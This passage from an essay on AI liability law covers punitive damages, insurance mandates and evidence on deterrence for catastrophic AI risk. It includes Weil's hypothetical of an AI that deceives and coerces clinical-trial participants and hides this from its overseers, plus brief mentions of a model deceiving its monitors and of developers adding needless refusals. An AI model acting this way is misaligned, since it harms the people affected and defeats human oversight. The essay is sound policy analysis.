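| $2 billion | 25% | 10 |

These thresholds apply to one safeguard at a time, so the remaining risk depends on which other safeguards are available. Suppose the annual risk starts at 6 percent and each safeguard costs $50 million and halves it. A developer that followed the Hand formula would buy six safeguards, leaving an annual risk of about 0.09 percent. A developer that was certain to pay $20 billion after a disaster would buy four, leaving about 0.4 percent. If it had a 25 percent chance of paying that amount, it would buy two, leaving 1.5 percent a year, or a 14 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster over ten years.

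The chance that a developer will have to pay varies widely with the kind of harm. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) matched New York hospital records with malpractice claims and found that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim. Many people harmed by a chatbot may not sue either. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Dividing one number by the other does not give the chance of a lawsuit, because many incidents never become public and one incident can lead to several suits.

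The victims of a $100 billion disaster would certainly sue, but to win they would have to trace the harm to one developer's model, prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it, and get past any federal law that displaced their claims. If they had a 60 percent chance of meeting each requirement, they would win about 22 percent of the time. Delay also helps the developer, because at 7 percent interest a payment due in ten years costs about half as much as one due today.

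### How much a developer could pay

A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about start-ups that sell AI legal advice, cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that a company disregards any liability beyond its assets. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. Once the damages have bankrupted the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

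The gap between the developer's interest and the public's therefore widens as the possible disaster grows. If the harm were $10 trillion, the Hand formula would require a $50 million safeguard that lowered the annual risk by just 1 in 200,000. A developer that could pay at most $20 billion would find the same safeguard financially worthwhile only if it lowered the annual risk by 1 in 400, or 500 times as much.

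The $20 billion figure comes from Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which estimates that no company can buy more insurance than that, even by combining policies. The richest developers could pay more. Trout found that in mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not have bankrupted them. It probably would have bankrupted the smaller start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had put in more money. For a company as rich as Alphabet, K could be the full $100 billion in the example, and its tolerance would depend mainly on its chance of losing in court.

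A rich parent company can still protect itself by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that after a 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution, the affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent compared with others. This is good evidence that companies take more risk when they stand to lose less money, although pollution is easier to measure than the chance of an AI disaster.

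Developers carry far less than $20 billion of insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (2026), cites a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. It also notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit a customer's claims to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. These terms do not bind strangers whom a model injures. Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). It also told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

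Extinction is the extreme case of a harm that courts could not remedy, because no claimant, defendant or court would be left. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil also includes disasters that would stop the legal system from working. In an extinction, the developers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to take care that the formula leaves out. But as Weil says, they would not weigh the deaths of eight billion other people as they would their own.

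### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when their system causes a smaller accident. Punitive damages would rise with the size and probability of the catastrophe the developer had risked, even if it never happened. In the paper's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so the participants receive that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

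The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total loss for which people can recover. The last fraction compares this injury with others the developer caused, and it is high if precautions against this injury would also have done a lot to prevent a catastrophe. A model that deceived its monitors would therefore lead to a much larger award than one that misquoted an air fare.

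If developers expected to pay N on average, they would face the whole risk and their threshold would fall to the Hand formula's. But in the clinical trial example, the developer pays only if an accident happens first. If the chance of such an accident were one in five, the developer would expect to pay $400 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To close that gap, the jury would have to raise the award from $2 billion to $10 billion, for $10 million of actual harm.

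Existing law is a serious obstacle even to the smaller award. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil accepts that claimants could seldom prove either. The Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to one. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. One precedent, TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), helps Weil, although the defendant there had acted in bad faith. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage.

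Weil replies that the recklessness rule does not fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that ordinary compensation deters too little. State legislatures could change the rule, and a statute would also give developers the fair warning that the Constitution requires. Weil argues that N is hard to estimate but that every policy on AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. Inaccurate estimates would be acceptable as long as juries did not err consistently in one direction. Experiments on hindsight and on jurors' anger at companies that weigh lives against costs make that condition doubtful.

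Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that punitive damages are so indirect a signal that developers might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey that rewards experts for honest answers. The fee's main advantage is that it would not depend on a small accident happening first. Like Weil's award, though, it would be only as accurate as the estimates used to set it.

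Weil does not expect courts to adopt the remedy on their own. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument about punitive damages in the 1990s but did not persuade judges. Weil also concedes that the remedy fails if smaller accidents do not precede catastrophes, or if developers learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

### When insurers would act as regulators

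An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to inspect the US nuclear plants it covers and adjusts premiums based on what they find. But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for covered losses. In 2025, Trout analyzed when insurers' oversight reduces risk more than coverage increases it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

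For frontier AI, Trout sees the most potential in preventing catastrophes that harm people other than customers, since ordinary competition does little to stop them. Trout's main concerns are that developers are racing for market share, that their founders may be overconfident, and that each company bears the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. Trout worries less that developers might be unable to pay, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

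Trout does not expect the market to supply this kind of insurance by itself, and proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. They would probably have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government could force existing insurers to form one. Trout warns that a requirement for about $100 million of cover against every kind of AI harm would change little.

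The B/K calculation shows a limit of this plan. An insurer that would pay at most $2 billion saves only $2 million a year, on average, when a safeguard lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it has no reason to offer a $50 million discount for installing one. It would have to influence the developer by setting conditions, such as requiring a safeguard that every competent engineer recommends, and by giving a cautious outsider access to the developer's records.

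Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would do even that well. When insurers began covering cyberattacks, they had little data and relied on questionnaires that missed technical details. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies that improved their security often saved nothing. Insurers also brought in lawyers after an attack to keep information out of later lawsuits, which made it harder to learn which defences worked.

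Insurance has worked better in other fields. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared leaks from underground fuel tanks in several American states over 14 years. After one state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent. An insurer can check a tank's age and construction, and it has records of thousands of earlier leaks. Insuring frontier AI is more like insuring against cyber risks, and there are no records of losses from AI's worst risks.

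Nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now makes about $16 billion available for an accident, most of which would be collected from all reactor operators after the accident. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because the public would bear the largest losses and, unlike with reactors, nobody knows which rules would make the technology safe. CSIS adds that reactors are few and easy to locate, whereas one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Trout (2024) views the nuclear precedent more favourably in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, but does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

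### Whether liability makes people more careful

Economists have looked for this effect by comparing places or periods with different liability rules, most often in medicine. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used a rule that stops active-duty American soldiers, but not their families, from suing over treatment at military hospitals. They found that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by 5 percent without measurably worse results for patients. Doctors had responded to the threat of lawsuits, but by providing extra care that did little good.

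Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose compared with states that had not changed their rules. Most studies do not find such an effect. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability was generally not associated with better care.

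The evidence on driving is also mixed. Starting in the 1970s, some states adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied all fifty states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. David Loughran (2001), using similar comparisons, found no significant effect. Drivers already risk death, prosecution and higher premiums, so the threat of a lawsuit may add little deterrence.

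Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) estimated that state laws limiting lawsuits, passed between 1981 and 2000, led overall to more than 10,000 fewer accidental deaths outside traffic. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of medicines and safety equipment, so people buy less of them. But states choose when to limit lawsuits, and other changes at the same time could explain some of the drop in deaths.

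Together, the studies suggest that people and companies respond to liability, but often in ways that don't improve safety. None of them measured precautions against a disaster that had never happened. Like the doctors, an AI developer could respond with measures that look careful in court but prevent few injuries, such as more warnings and refusals.

### Three forecasts

Weil expects liability to work best as the main form of control, with regulation filling the gaps. The case for this is strongest while the United States has no general federal limit on frontier AI, because a negligence claim needs no new statute or agency. Developers also know more than Congress does about making models safer, and fear of liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But Weil's version depends on strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Weil wants legislatures to provide these,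 so the proposal is not a forecast of what courts will do under existing law.

Ramakrishnan argues the opposite, that liability is inadequate unless regulators can investigate models before anyone gets hurt. The calculations above support this view for catastrophes, since the threat of damages stops growing once they exceed what a company can pay. Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion and approve of California's decision to concentrate on reporting. They note that the state's 2025 law limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. A fine of that size would not by itself justify spending $50 million on a safeguard, although victims could still claim damages.

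CSIS worries that liability will stop people from using AI at all. State officials have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies, according to a news report it cites, and many businesses will not do anything they cannot insure. This is still largely a prediction, and one of the insurers, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the extra cost of strict liability could exceed the benefit in safety, because many injured people already have health insurance and customers would pay for much of the same cover twice.

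Older industries provide evidence for and against this fear. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that manufacturers facing moderate liability costs spent more on research, while very high costs reduced research spending. At the average level of liability costs, the increase was 15 percent. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied medical implants after patients sued companies that had supplied the plastics inside them. Suppliers withdrew, and inventors patented far fewer new implants. A developer whose model runs inside a cheap medical app is in a similar position to those suppliers, since it earns little from the app but could face a large claim.

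Each of the three forecasts may therefore hold for a different kind of harm. Lawsuits are likely to set the working standard for common injuries that victims can trace to a chatbot, and to discourage some medical uses whose benefits developers cannot charge for. For catastrophes, the second forecast has the best support.

### The duties lawsuits would probably create

If the present cases continue, courts will probably require developers to fix faults they know about. When a developer knows about a fault, there is less room to dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and the cost of a repair is easier to prove than the cost of designing a different model. Courts are nearly as likely to require developers to monitor agents during testing, because the Hugging Face attack has put every developer on notice. They will probably also expect developers to test for dangers that other companies already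 test for, and to give specific warnings about dangers that users cannot see.

Developers' published safety promises will matter even where the duty of care is uncertain, because a state can sue over a misleading statement about safety. This could encourage developers to make vague promises, which are harder to break. California's law does not prevent this, because it lets each developer choose how demanding its safety plan is.

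These duties could considerably reduce the risk of frequent injuries. If a fault in a chatbot leads to 20 successful claims a year at $5 million each, the developer saves money by spending $50 million to prevent more than half of them. It can also count the claims to see whether the repair worked, but it gets no such feedback on its precautions against catastrophe if it has never caused one.

Damages claims are very unlikely to produce a numeric limit on catastrophic risk. Jurors seldom state a probability, later juries would not have to follow it if they did, and the Hand formula sets no fixed limit. Any number is more likely to come from a settlement with state governments, an insurer's conditions or a statute, and courts would then enforce it. A settlement might require a developer to block a stated share of attempts to misuse its model.

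If safeguards cost what the earlier example assumes, lawsuits alone would let a developer with $20 billion to lose run roughly a 0.4 to 1.5 percent annual risk of a $100 billion disaster. At $13 million per life, that disaster is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. Britain's HSE considers even a 0.02 percent annual risk of an accident that kills 50 people intolerable. Real developers may run less risk than the formula suggests because they also care about their reputation, customers and survival, which it leaves out. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). The formula also leaves out competition, which pushes developers to take more risk.

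The estimate would fall if an appeals court treated the release of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, a legislature adopted Weil's punitive damages, or insurers started selling multibillion-dollar policies that depended on engineers' inspections. Internal documents would be especially informative if they showed that a developer paid for an expensive safeguard because its lawyers insisted. The estimate should rise if Congress overrides state damages claims, or if a developer goes bankrupt after an accident and leaves its victims unpaid while its rivals carry on as before. The best evidence would come from comparing developers' safety spending and accident rates before and after a large verdict, as economists have done for hospitals, but no jury has yet returned such a verdict over a frontier model.
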